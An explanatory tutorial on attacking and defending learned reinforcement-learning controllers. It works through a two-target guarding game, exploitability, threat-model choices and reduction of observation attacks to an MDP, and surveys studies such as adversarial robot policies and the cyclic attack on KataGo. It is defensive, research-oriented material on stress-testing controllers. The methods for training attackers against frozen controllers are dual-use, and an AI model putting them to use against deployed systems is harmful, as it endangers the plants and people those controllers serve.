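# Adaptive and recursively reasoning adversaries against learned controllers

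## Learned controllers and the attackers they face

A learned controller is a trained policy that maps observations or histories of observations to actions. Most are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in an environment (usually a simulator), receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) lists robotics, autonomous systems, intelligent transportation and industrial control among the uses. Learned controllers can also defend computer networks or play games. The physical or computer system that a controller runs is called the plant.

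Training fits a controller to the conditions it meets, but an attacker deliberately chooses conditions to make the controller do badly. The defender, who trains, deploys or monitors the controller, therefore wants to know how badly it can do when someone looks for its weak points. This depends on whether the attacker adapts to the defence, what the attacker knows that the defender does not, and how well the attacker can predict the defender's thinking.

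### Policies, decision processes and games

Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, use the example of a program that lands a spaceship. The program receives the craft's position, angle and angular velocity, and a signal for whether its legs touch the ground. It can fire the main engine, the left thruster or the right thruster, or do nothing. The policy is the rule that maps those readings to one of the four actions, or to probabilities over them.

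The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $R(s,a)$ and a transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action alone. In the version that Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, set out, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return

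$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Security analysis usually flips the sign and speaks of loss. The formula is an average over the luck of the environment, and it has no place for an opponent.

Often the controller observes only part of the state, which is called partial observability. Gross and colleagues add an observation function that maps each state to what the controller receives, which may leave out information such as the hidden dynamics of a physical system. A policy may therefore need the history of observations. A lander that measures its height but not its speed cannot choose well from one reading, but it can work out how fast it is falling from two successive readings.

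A two-player Markov game puts the opponent into the model. Both players act in each state, the next state depends on both actions, and in the zero-sum case one player's loss is the other's gain. Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, point out that fixing one player's policy turns the game back into a Markov decision process for the other. If the controller $\pi$ stays fixed and the attacker plays action $b$, the attacker faces the transition rule

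$$P^{\pi}(s' \mid s,b) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a,b).$$

The attacker's problem is now an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so the methods used to train the controller can also be used to train an attacker against it.

### A guarding game with two targets

The rest of the vocabulary is easiest to learn from a game small enough to solve by hand. A defender has one guard and two targets, worth 2 and 1. The attacker hits one target without seeing where the guard stands in that round. The defender loses nothing if that target is guarded and loses the target's value if it isn't. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

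This is a very simple case of what Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, call a security game. Police at Los Angeles International Airport used a program built on such games, ARMOR, to place road checkpoints and dog patrols. (The deployed games were not zero-sum, since attackers and defenders rarely value targets in exactly opposite ways.)

Suppose the defender guards the larger target with probability $p$. A hit on the larger target then costs $2(1-p)$ on average, and a hit on the smaller costs $p$. The attacker's best response, the policy that does best against one given, fixed opponent policy, is to hit the larger target when $p$ is below 2/3 and the smaller when $p$ is above it. The controller's worst-case loss is what it suffers against the best response available within the stated threat, here the greater of the two costs. It is smallest where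 they are equal:

$$2(1-p) = p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{2}{3}, \quad \text{loss} = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The attacker can make the same calculation. If it attacks the more valuable target with probability $q$, the defender's expected loss is $1-q$ from guarding that target and $2q$ from guarding the less valuable one. These are equal at $q = 1/3$, where the expected loss is again 2/3. The attacker chooses the less valuable target two times out of three because the guard is usually at the other one.

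So the defender can hold the loss to 2/3 and the attacker can enforce 2/3. That number is the game value. The two policies form a Nash equilibrium, a pair from which neither side gains by deviating alone. Writing $L(\pi,\sigma)$ for the expected loss of controller $\pi$ against attacker $\sigma$, the general definitions are

$$W(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} L(\pi,\sigma), \qquad v = \min_{\pi}\max_{\sigma} L(\pi,\sigma), \qquad E(\pi) = W(\pi) - v,$$

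where $W$ is the worst-case loss, $v$ the game value and $E$ the exploitability. A defender who always guards the larger target has a worst-case loss of 1, because the attacker hits the smaller one every time. The exploitability of that policy is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

| Defender's policy | Attacker always hits the larger | Attacker always hits the smaller | Attacker flips a coin | Worst-case loss | Exploitability |
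|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard the larger | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Guard the larger with probability 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Flip a coin | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Always guard the smaller | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4/3 |

Papers use "exploitability" for different quantities, so their numbers may not be comparable. The per-player gap above follows *Approximate Exploitability* by Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), who use the word only for the average of that gap over both players. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses it for the worst-case return itself, without subtracting the game value. Freihaut and colleagues report a "Nash gap", which adds up both sides' shortfalls. If the defender always guards the larger target and the attacker always hits it, the Nash gap is 1, of which only 1/3 is the defender's.

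In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a policy first and the other responds to it. A deployed controller often fits this description, since an attacker who obtains a copy or watches it for long enough responds to a policy already in place. Korzhyk and colleagues give a two-by-two game in which one player earns 1 in the only Nash equilibrium but 2.5 by committing openly to a coin flip. They note, however, that the Nash and Stackelberg solutions agree in finite two-player zero-sum games. A defender who guards the larger target with probability 2/3 can publish that number and still lose only 2/3 on average, provided each round's draw stays secret.

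### Four kinds of attacker

A fixed attacker follows one policy whatever the defender does, so it is in effect part of the environment, and the security analysis reduces to estimating the defender's average loss. If the attacker flips a coin between the targets, the defender's best policy is to always guard the larger one, which loses 1/2 a round. The equilibrium policy would lose 2/3. Equilibrium play can also fall short of the best possible result against weak opponents in larger games. Timbers and colleagues pitted a near-equilibrium strategy for Leduc poker, a small version of poker used in research, against a badly flawed learned player, and it won only about 30% of the maximum possible.

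An adaptive attacker changes its policy, its model of the opponent, or both, in response to the defence it faces. Even a simple one tries the smaller target after finding the guard at the larger one often enough, and the loss rises to 1. If the defender moves the guard to the smaller target, the attacker returns to the larger one and the loss is 2. Both sides keep switching because no pair of unmixed choices is stable. Against such an attacker, the defender has to judge a policy by its worst-case loss instead of its record against past attackers.

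The defender does not have to use the history of play even if the attacker does, at least when both sides see the state. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) notes that its finite zero-sum games always have a Nash equilibrium in Markov policies, as opposed to general policies, which use the entire history. Real attackers may also be only partly adaptive. Chen and Hong (2023) study one that mixes best responses with a fixed, "stubborn" strategy, and they warn that the defender's Stackelberg strategy may then perform worse. In the two-target game, however, the equilibrium policy loses 2/3 to every such mixture, so the attacker's stubbornness neither hurts nor helps the defender.

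A concealing attacker has private information that the defender can only infer from its behaviour, so it tries to limit what its behaviour reveals. Suppose that only the attacker knows which target is worth 2, and that the defender thinks both equally likely. In a single round, the lowest average loss the defender can guarantee is 1, for instance by flipping a coin to decide which target to guard. If the attacker keeps hitting the valuable target, however, the defender learns which one it is and can then hold the average loss to 2/3 a round. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, describe the same tension in poker, where players reveal something about their private cards by acting on them. The standard treatment gives each player a private type, and the other players update their beliefs about it by Bayes' rule. Zhu (2025) sets out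 this approach for cybersecurity in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*. The analysis then has to track the defender's beliefs as well as the plant, and account for both the damage each attack does and the information it reveals.

A recursively reasoning attacker bases its choices on how it expects the defender to reason. For example, when a defender can guard only one of two targets, the obvious choice is the larger. An attacker who expects this hits the smaller target, and the defender loses 1. A defender who anticipates that attack guards the smaller target, but an attacker who reasons one step further hits the larger one, and the defender loses 2. Level-k models count these steps of reasoning. The defender has to allow for being wrong about how many steps the attacker takes, because a policy tuned to one depth of reasoning may be the worst possible choice against the next.

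Guarding with probability 2/3 avoids the regress, since the attacker gets 2/3 however deeply it thinks. Nobody can compute the equivalent policy for most real controllers. Zhu adds that equilibrium analysis may not be enough when an engagement is short, the system keeps changing and the players are still learning. The four kinds of attacker can also overlap. An intruder in a computer network may well hide what it knows, learn from each response and try to predict the defender in the same campaign.

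### Why averages and noise tests say little about the worst case

Most reported results for learned controllers are averages, which can rank policies in the wrong order. Always guarding the larger target has an expected loss of 1/2 against the coin-flipping attacker, compared with 2/3 for the equilibrium policy. But its expected loss rises to 1 against an attacker who responds to the policy, while the equilibrium policy's stays at 2/3.

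Measures of the worst outcomes have the same problem. The library of Mohan and colleagues reports mean and median return, along with Conditional Value at Risk, the average over the worst share of episodes. In the worst tenth of rounds against the same coin-flipping attacker, always guarding the larger target loses 1 per round. The equilibrium policy loses 2, because the larger target is both open and under attack in one round in six. Conditional Value at Risk therefore favours the exploitable policy even more strongly than the mean does. Both statistics summarise chance outcomes against a given attacker, whereas worst-case loss is the highest average loss that any attacker can cause. Mohan and colleagues also compute their measures under deliberate attacks, but the results still describe only those attacks.

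Poker provides the clearest measurements of how much a program's results against ordinary opponents can differ from its exploitability, which is how much it can lose to an opponent that targets its weaknesses. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the margins in matches among the top three programs were less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is a forced opening bet). Lisý and Bowling then played a simple attacker against the second- and third-placed programs and two older entries. Each lost more than 3,180 thousandths per hand, while a player who folds every hand loses 750. Act1, which proved the least exploitable of the four, had lost its competition match to the more exploitable Slumbot. *DeepStack* (2017), which presents a poker program of that name, likewise describes two strategies that tie head to head but differ vastly in exploitability.

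Exploitability does not account for how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs to find the exploit, which is sensible for a defender whose attackers have limited budgets.

Tests with random noise don't establish a controller's worst case. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) includes such a test and explains that the noise uses no information about the policy, so it checks robustness to general disturbances such as sensor error. Gross and colleagues prefer to treat random noise as a special kind of adversarial attack. That is reasonable, but noise is then only one fixed attacker, and the worst case is a maximum over all the attackers the threat allows.

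The gap between random noise and a deliberate attack can be large. For example, a controller's action might depend on the sum of 25 sensor readings, each of which can be shifted by at most $\varepsilon$. Shifts of size $\varepsilon$ with random signs mostly cancel and typically move the sum by about $5\varepsilon$. An attacker who knows the policy can push every reading the same way and move the sum by $25\varepsilon$. With $d$ readings the ratio is about $\sqrt{d}$, so noise becomes a weaker test as the controller takes in more readings. Robustness to attack also doesn't guarantee robustness to noise. In the driving experiments, one method trained to withstand attacks on its policy changed its actions by more than 0.2 in a few cases under random noise, while the paper's own method stayed within 0.15.

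Replacing the noise with a trained attacker is an improvement, but it gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss because a better attacker may exist. Andam and colleagues found that the training settings that produce the strongest attacker against one controller are often ineffective against another, so a controller can look robust merely because nobody tuned the attack to it. They ran 2,328 learned attackers against each controller, whereas earlier work typically used 30 to 200.

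## Stating what the attacker can touch, know and change

Two analysts who assume different attackers will report different worst-case losses for the same controller. The defender should therefore write down the threat model before running any test. It must specify the channel through which the attacker acts, what the attacker knows, the attacker's budget and objective, and when each side moves.

Adding a camera to the guarding game shows how much these choices matter. The camera reports which target the attacker is heading for, and the controller sends the guard there. With accurate reports the loss is 0, compared with 2/3 for the best policy without a camera.

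### Five choices to make before testing

The channel is the part of the system that the attacker can alter. An attacker that can only choose targets gains nothing against the camera-guided controller. If it can also falsify the camera's report, it hits the larger target while the camera reports the smaller one. The defender then loses 2 in every round, three times its loss without a camera.

The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts attacks by whether they target the state or observations, the actions, the reward, or the model itself. Attacks on rewards mostly happen during training, but some controllers keep adapting to rewards while in use. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies an attacker who corrupts the reward of such a controller in a fixed fraction of time steps. Many attackers have no access to any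 of these targets and can only act in an environment they share with the controller. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of pedestrians, who can affect a self-driving car's camera image but cannot edit its pixels at will.

An attacker may know the controller's weights, be able to run it and watch what it does, or have only recordings of its behaviour. A threat statement should list this access explicitly, because the usual labels are too loose. Gleave and colleagues use "black-box" to mean unlimited access to the controller's actions, while *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) calls much the same arrangement "grey-box". The black-box attacker in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cannot inspect the controller and instead trains a substitute in the same environment. In *Demonstration-Guided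 Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker prepares from recordings of safe operation, possibly of a different controller, and sends no test queries. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes an attacker who can alter observations but not read them.

Limiting what the attacker knows rules out some attackers, so it cannot raise the worst-case loss, but it may lower that loss less than the defender hopes. The attack in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) requires only the ability to run the controller many times, not access to its weights or gradients. Hiding the weights is therefore weak protection if attackers can get a working copy.

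The budget limits how much the attacker can alter, how often, and with how much computation. In the guarding game, suppose that each attempt to falsify a report succeeds with probability $\beta$. A controller that always trusts the camera loses $2\beta$ a round in the worst case. A defender who knows $\beta$ can do better by sometimes guarding the larger target even when the camera names the smaller one. If the defender does this with probability $x$, a hit on the larger target costs $2\beta(1-x)$ and a hit on the smaller costs $\beta + (1-\beta)x$. The worst-case loss is smallest where these are equal:

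$$2\beta(1-x) = \beta + (1-\beta)x \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}, \quad \text{loss} = \frac{2\beta}{1+\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1/3$ the trusting controller loses 2/3 and the adjusted one loses 1/2. At $\beta = 1/2$ the adjusted loss reaches 2/3 and stops rising, because the defender can always ignore the camera. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) reports a similar curve for an attacker with a limited budget for making a controller mistake one of two environments for the other. The greatest damage rises until the budget reaches 0.711, in that example's units, and then stays at about 44.3% of the highest value the controller could expect without the attack. A test at one budget can't show whether the loss is still rising or has levelled off, so the defender should test several.

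Timing covers the order in which the two sides fix their policies and the order of events within a single step. If the controller stays fixed after deployment, the defender commits first and the attacker responds. Within a step, it matters whether the attacker sees the guard's position before choosing a target. If the attacker does see the guard's position in the original game without a camera, randomising no longer helps the defender. The defender's best policy is then to always guard the larger target, and the loss is 1 instead of 2/3.

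The objective is what the attacker tries to achieve. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) writes it as a reward function $g(s,a,r)$ for the attacker. If $g = -r$, the attacker wants the controller to earn as little reward as possible. If $g$ is 1 whenever the controller's action matches a chosen policy and 0 otherwise, the attacker wants the controller to follow that policy. The worst-case loss covers both objectives because it is the maximum over every permitted attacker, whatever its motive.

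That holds only if the loss counts every harm the defender cares about. The attacker in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to raise the safety cost of a group of controllers while leaving their reward intact, so that a defender who measures only reward won't notice the attack.

*CIVA* (2026) describes its attacker briefly, but in enough detail that another team could build the same one. The target is a fixed, pretrained controller that reads 64-by-64-pixel images. The attacker can alter only those images, by at most 24/255 of the brightness range per pixel, and has full access to the parts of the network that choose actions and estimate value. It must finish each alteration before the next step, using only current and past frames and a few rounds of computation.

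### Why a frozen controller becomes part of the environment

Gleave and colleagues point out that operators of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Freezing also turns the attacker's problem into an ordinary Markov decision process. For an attacker who acts in a shared environment, this takes only the averaging over the controller's actions given earlier. An attack on the observations needs one more idea, which is to treat the false reading as the attacker's action. Each step then runs as follows:

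1. The plant is in state $s$. The attacker sees $s$ and picks a false reading $\hat{s}$ from the allowed set $B(s)$.
2. The controller receives $\hat{s}$ and takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid \hat{s})$.
3. The plant moves from its true state $s$ to $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$, and the controller earns $R(s,a,s')$.

The attacker doesn't choose $a$, but its choice of $\hat{s}$ fixes the probability of each $a$. Summing over the controller's actions removes them from the description and leaves the attacker's transition function:

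$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s,\hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s,a).$$

The attacker's reward is minus what the controller earns on average, given that the plant moved from $s$ to $s'$:

$$\hat{R}(s,\hat{s},s') = -\,\frac{\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s,a)\, R(s,a,s')}{\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s,a)} \qquad \text{for } \hat{s} \in B(s).$$

The attacker's reward for a reading outside $B(s)$ is a large negative constant, so an optimal attacker never uses one. Both functions depend only on the current state and the attacker's current choice, so the attacker's problem is a Markov decision process.

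Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), who set out this model in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, also give the equation for the controller's value under the best attack:

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for $V$ converges to the answer. In a plant with few enough states to list, this gives the controller's exact worst case under the stated threat.

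Their three-state example shows how far that can be from normal performance. With two actions and a discount factor of 0.99, the best ordinary policy has a value of 100 from every state. An attacker that can replace any reading with any other makes this policy choose wrongly every time, and its value drops to 0. A policy that ignores its readings and flips a coin has a value of 50 with or without the attack. Always taking the first action has a value of 100 from two of the states but 0 from the third. No policy based on the current reading alone is best from every starting state, so the defender also has to say which starting states matter.

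If the controller has a memory, the reduction must include the contents of that memory in the attacker's state. If the attacker sees only part of the plant's state, its problem becomes a partially observable decision process, as *SUB-PLAY* (2024) shows for games between teams. The reduction fails in this form if the controller keeps learning in deployment, because $\pi$ then changes in response to the attack.

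### When an optimal defence can be computed

Solving the attacker's decision process gives the best attack on one controller. McMahan and colleagues extend this method to several channels at once, then consider the choice of controller. They divide each time step into four moments, when the attacker can replace the plant's state, the observation, the action and the reward, in that order. The attacker's decision process, which they call a meta-MDP, tracks what has already happened within the step. Its discount factor is $\gamma^{1/4}$, so four moments discount the future as much as one ordinary step.

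This larger process grows only polynomially with the original one. The attacker can therefore compute an optimal attack in polynomial time, provided that rewards take finitely many values or that it cannot alter them. It can also learn the attack from a polynomial number of samples without knowing the plant or the controller beforehand. (Polynomial here is relative to the number of states, which is itself enormous for a controller that reads camera images.)

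The defender has to choose a policy before the attacker responds to it, so McMahan and colleagues treat defence as a Stackelberg game, which they rewrite as a turn-based one. Within each step, the attacker can falsify the observation before the controller takes its turn, and the controller sees only the falsified version. If the attacker's only goal is to hurt the defender, a Nash equilibrium of this game gives an optimal defence.

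Finding the best defence is NP-hard in general, so a polynomial-time method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which no such method is known. The proof starts from a control problem with partial observability, in which the controller sees only a reading $o(s)$ of each state $s$. It then recreates that problem using a fully observable plant and an attacker whose only option is to replace $s$ with $o(s)$. The best defence against this attacker is the solution to the original problem. Finding even an approximately optimal policy for that problem is NP-hard when the policy can use only the current reading. The difficulty comes from the controller's lack of information, so it remains even when the attacker is weak and completely predictable.

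McMahan and colleagues show that an optimal Markovian defence takes only polynomial time to compute under these conditions:

- the controller can observe the full state, and the attacker cannot falsify what it sees;
- rewards take finitely many values, or the attacker cannot alter them;
- the attacker is purely hostile, or the task has a fixed number of steps.

With a fixed number of steps, the defender works backwards from the last one. At each state it tries every action, finds the attacker's best reply, and keeps the action with the best result for the defender. This method is enough because the attacker sees the controller's action before replying, so randomising gains the defender nothing. In the guarding game without a camera, however, the attacker chooses a target without seeing the guard. A defender who used the turn-based method there would always guard the larger target and lose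 1, when randomising could reduce the expected loss to 2/3.

A 10-by-10 grid illustrates the theory. The controller has 20 steps to cross from one corner to the goal in the opposite corner. It gets a reward of 1 for each step at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters a lava cell. Its best policy gets a total reward of 3. The attacker can interfere only in two unmonitored regions near the other corners.

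| Channel | Controller's total reward under the best attack |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3 |
| Plant's state | 0 |
| Observations | −100 |
| Actions | −160 |

The optimal defence takes a route between the two regions and still earns 3. This case is favourable because a safe route of the same length exists. McMahan and colleagues caution that an optimal defence may be of little use against an attacker who is too powerful. The ranking of channels is also specific to this grid. Altering the plant's state, which sounds like the strongest attack, did the least damage because the controller left the lava immediately.

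### Attackers who see, guess at or cannot see the defence

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) varies the attacker's knowledge while keeping the rest of the threat the same. An intruder is already inside a computer network and moves along an attack graph, whose edges are the steps that known vulnerabilities allow. The defender places a limited number of sensors, each of which catches any intruder who reaches it. The defender receives no alerts between deployments and assumes the intruder could be at any node except a target.

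The defender's loss is the probability that the intruder reaches a target before the defender next acts. In the experiments, the intruder takes an average of two steps per defensive action, so it completes at least $n$ steps before the defender next acts with probability $(2/3)^n$. This probability is 44.4% for two steps and 13.2% for five.

Kouam and Rass compare three intruders, each of whom plans a route by solving a Markov decision process. The first sees exactly where the sensors are. The second has a belief about their positions, and the defender shapes that belief by planting misleading clues. The defender doesn't know the belief itself but knows the distribution it is drawn from. The third intruder is blind and assumes that every permitted placement is equally likely.

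Kouam and Rass give a worked example with one sensor and three routes to the target. Two short routes, through nodes B and C, succeed with probability 0.80 if unguarded, and a longer one through D and E succeeds with probability 0.35. An intruder who sees the sensor can always take an unguarded short route, so its success rate is 0.80 wherever the sensor is placed. They report a success rate of 0.60 for an intruder who believes the sensor is equally likely to be at any of the four nodes. This is the average over those four positions when the intruder takes the route through B. Their method recommends placing the sensor at B, which stops this intruder every time.

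Kouam and Rass allow only fixed placements, on the grounds that network operators find randomised ones hard to carry out. This restriction is expensive. A defender who flips a coin between B and C each time holds the intruder to 0.40 on either short route, even if the intruder knows about the coin. The guarding game without a camera shows the same pattern:

| What the attacker knows | Loss in the guarding game | Intruder's success in the six-node network |
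|---|---|---|
| Sees where the guard or sensor is | 1 | 0.80 |
| Knows the probabilities but not the draw | 2/3 | 0.40 |
| Assumes every position is equally likely, and the defender knows this | 0 | 0 |

The zeros depend on the defender correctly predicting a fixed attacker. In the guarding game, an attacker who assumes a coin flip goes for the larger target, and the defender is waiting there. The loss rises to 1 if the attacker works this out. Kouam and Rass describe blindness as the defender's best case, and the result shouldn't count as a security guarantee.

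They also test their methods on three larger graphs, against a defender who guards the shortest routes and one who places sensors at random. For MARA, an industrial robot arm whose graph has 9 nodes, the optimal placement beats both by concentrating sensors on nodes near the targets. For MiR100, a mobile warehouse robot with 16 nodes, all three kinds of intruder lead to the same placement and the same success rates, because most routes pass through a few bottlenecks and knowing where the sensors are hardly helps. With five sensors placed this way, the intruder succeeds with probability 0.025, compared with 0.167 when the defender guards the shortest routes.

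The largest graph, with 33 nodes, comes from Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application. It has many independent routes and no single bottleneck, and the best placement depends on what the intruder knows. The intruder's success under the optimal placements falls from about 0.375 with one sensor to 0.09 with five, while guarding the shortest routes with five sensors leaves it at 0.275. Defenders should therefore look at the routes first, because if the attacker has only one good route, they needn't spend much effort estimating what it knows.

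### Matching the threat to a model

In the remaining cases, both sides can still choose their policies and at least one lacks information. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) models network defence as a partially observable stochastic game, in which each side can act on its own history of observations. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) calls much the same structure a partially observable Markov game. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) uses a one-sided version, in which only the defender lacks information.

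| Threat | Model |
|---|---|
| Frozen controller; attacker sees the full state | Markov decision process for the attacker |
| Frozen controller; attacker sees part of the state | Partially observable decision process for the attacker |
| Fixed attacker acting in the shared environment | Markov decision process for the defender, if it sees the full state |
| Fixed attacker falsifying observations | Partially observable decision process for the defender |
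| Both sides adapt, see the state and move at once | Two-player Markov game |
| Adaptive attacker alters states or actions after seeing them | Turn-based game, solvable in polynomial time under the conditions above |
| Adaptive attacker falsifies observations | Partially observable turn-based game, NP-hard in general |
| Both sides adapt; only the attacker sees the full state | One-sided partially observable stochastic game |
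| Both sides adapt; neither sees the full state | Partially observable stochastic game |

The most damaging specification error is accidentally letting the defender move last. This happens whenever someone tunes a defence against an attacker and then reports the result against that same attacker. The remedy is to freeze the defended controller and then train a new attacker against it.

Analysts can also assume that the attacker knows too much. An attacker who knows the defender's policy does not necessarily see each random draw, and treating the two as the same raises the calculated loss in the six-node network from 0.40 to 0.80. It also hides the benefit of randomising, so the defender may never consider it.

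The word "robust" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to different channels. Zhang and colleagues (2021) warn that some work on robust reinforcement learning deals with worst-case changes to the plant, such as different friction or mass, while the controller still sees the true state. Such guarantees don't cover falsified sensor readings.

Budgets also need units, because many controllers rescale their inputs, and a limit of 0.1 on the raw reading can describe a very different attacker from a limit of 0.1 on the rescaled one. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* applies its limit to raw readings and notes that its budgets are therefore specific to each environment.

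## Testing a fixed controller by training an attacker against it

When the controller is frozen, the attacker's decision process usually has too many states to solve exactly. The attacker also rarely knows the transition rule, because the next state depends on what the controller does as well as on the rules of the contest. Gleave and colleagues point out that an attacker without the controller's weights has to learn how it behaves by playing against it. The practical test is therefore to train an attacker by reinforcement learning and measure how much the controller loses to it. That loss is only a lower bound on the worst case, so most of the effort goes into making the attacker strong.

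### The procedure

1. Freeze a copy of the whole controller, including its weights, any search or filtering that surrounds them, and the settings it will use in deployment.
2. Fix the attacker's access and budget, and hold every attack to the same limits.
3. Measure how the controller does against ordinary opponents, an opponent that acts at random and one that does nothing.
4. Train the attacker several times from different starting points.
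5. Repeat the test with the controller using more and less computation per decision, if it has such a setting.
6. Pick the strongest attacker, measure it again on new episodes, and report its success together with its cost.

Most of the attackers described below learn from a reward that depends on the final result, such as one that is positive for a win and negative for a loss. A new attacker that loses every game learns almost nothing from this. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses two language models to design a more informative reward. One model writes several candidate reward functions, and an attacker trains briefly under each. The other reads the training records and picks the best candidate, which the first model then tries to improve. For a sumo contest, the resulting rewards include penalties for tilting and bonuses for unbalancing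 the opponent.

Jiang and colleagues also train a separate policy to find critical states, where replacing the controller's action with a random one does the most harm. The attacker gets extra reward for exploiting those states. The search overrides the controller's actions, so the attacker needs a copy of the controller that it can run in a simulator.

The new episodes in the last step correct for luck in selecting the best attacker. If five attackers each have a true win rate of 50% and play 50 games, the highest observed win rate will be about 58% on average.

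In the guarding game, halving the exploitability of the frozen controller roughly quadruples the number of tries an attacker needs to find the better target. Suppose the controller guards the larger target with probability 0.6 instead of 2/3. Hitting the larger target then gains 0.8 a round on average and hitting the smaller gains 0.6, so the worst-case loss is 0.8 and the exploitability is about 0.13. An attacker who doesn't know the 0.6 has to try each target about 120 times before the difference between them reaches two standard errors. If the controller guards the larger target with probability 0.633, the exploitability is half as large and the attacker needs about 460 tries at each.

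### Robot contests

Gleave and colleagues attacked controllers that another team had trained for two-player contests between simulated robots. The controllers had learned by self-play, in which a program trains against versions of itself or its training partner, for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. The attackers trained for 20 million time steps. They used proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, and received a reward only at the end of each episode. Gleave and colleagues trained five attackers from different random seeds against each controller and reported the median and range.

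In the contest You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner has to cross a finish line and its opponent has to stop it. An ordinary opponent succeeds 47% of the time, while the trained attacker succeeds 86%. The attacker lies on the ground in a contorted position, never standing up, and the runner falls over without being touched.

Strange behaviour alone does not explain the attacker's success, since opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time in this contest. Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's readings of its opponent's position with a constant. The blinded runner beat the attacker in 99% of episodes, although the ordinary opponent now stopped it 78% of the time. The attack therefore works through what the runner observes. Since a runner with the same body can beat the attacker easily, the attacker's 86% win rate reflects a flaw in the controller rather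 than an impossible task.

The attack was less successful in sumo, where a robot that falls over loses. The attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One controller fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it, but the attacker won only 62% and 45% of episodes against two others, which was worse than ordinary opponents did. The attacker also did poorly against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that controllers are easier to attack when they take in more readings that the attacker can influence. The humanoid takes in 24 such readings and the four-legged robot takes in 15. The evidence for this is thin, since a four-legged robot is also harder to knock over.

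### The cyclic attack on KataGo

These robots were not especially good at their tasks, so a stronger controller might have been safe. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In this board game, two players take turns placing stones, capture groups by surrounding them, and score points for territory.

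KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. It looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, and the amount of search is measured in visits, the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional with no search and better than any human with more than about 128 visits. Their attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot read the weights. During a game, the attacker can only place stones or pass.

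Wang and colleagues train the attacker with a method they call victim-play. The attacker plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and learns only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo.

The attacker also needs a different tree search. Ordinary search adds one position at a time to a tree of possible continuations. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly chooses a next position $c$ from position $x$ until it reaches one that is not yet in the tree. On its own turns it picks the $c$ with the highest value of

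$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha\,\hat{\pi}(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar{V}(c)$ is the average estimated value of the positions examined so far in that branch, $\hat{\pi}(c)$ is the probability the network gives the move, $S$ counts the positions in a branch, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried.

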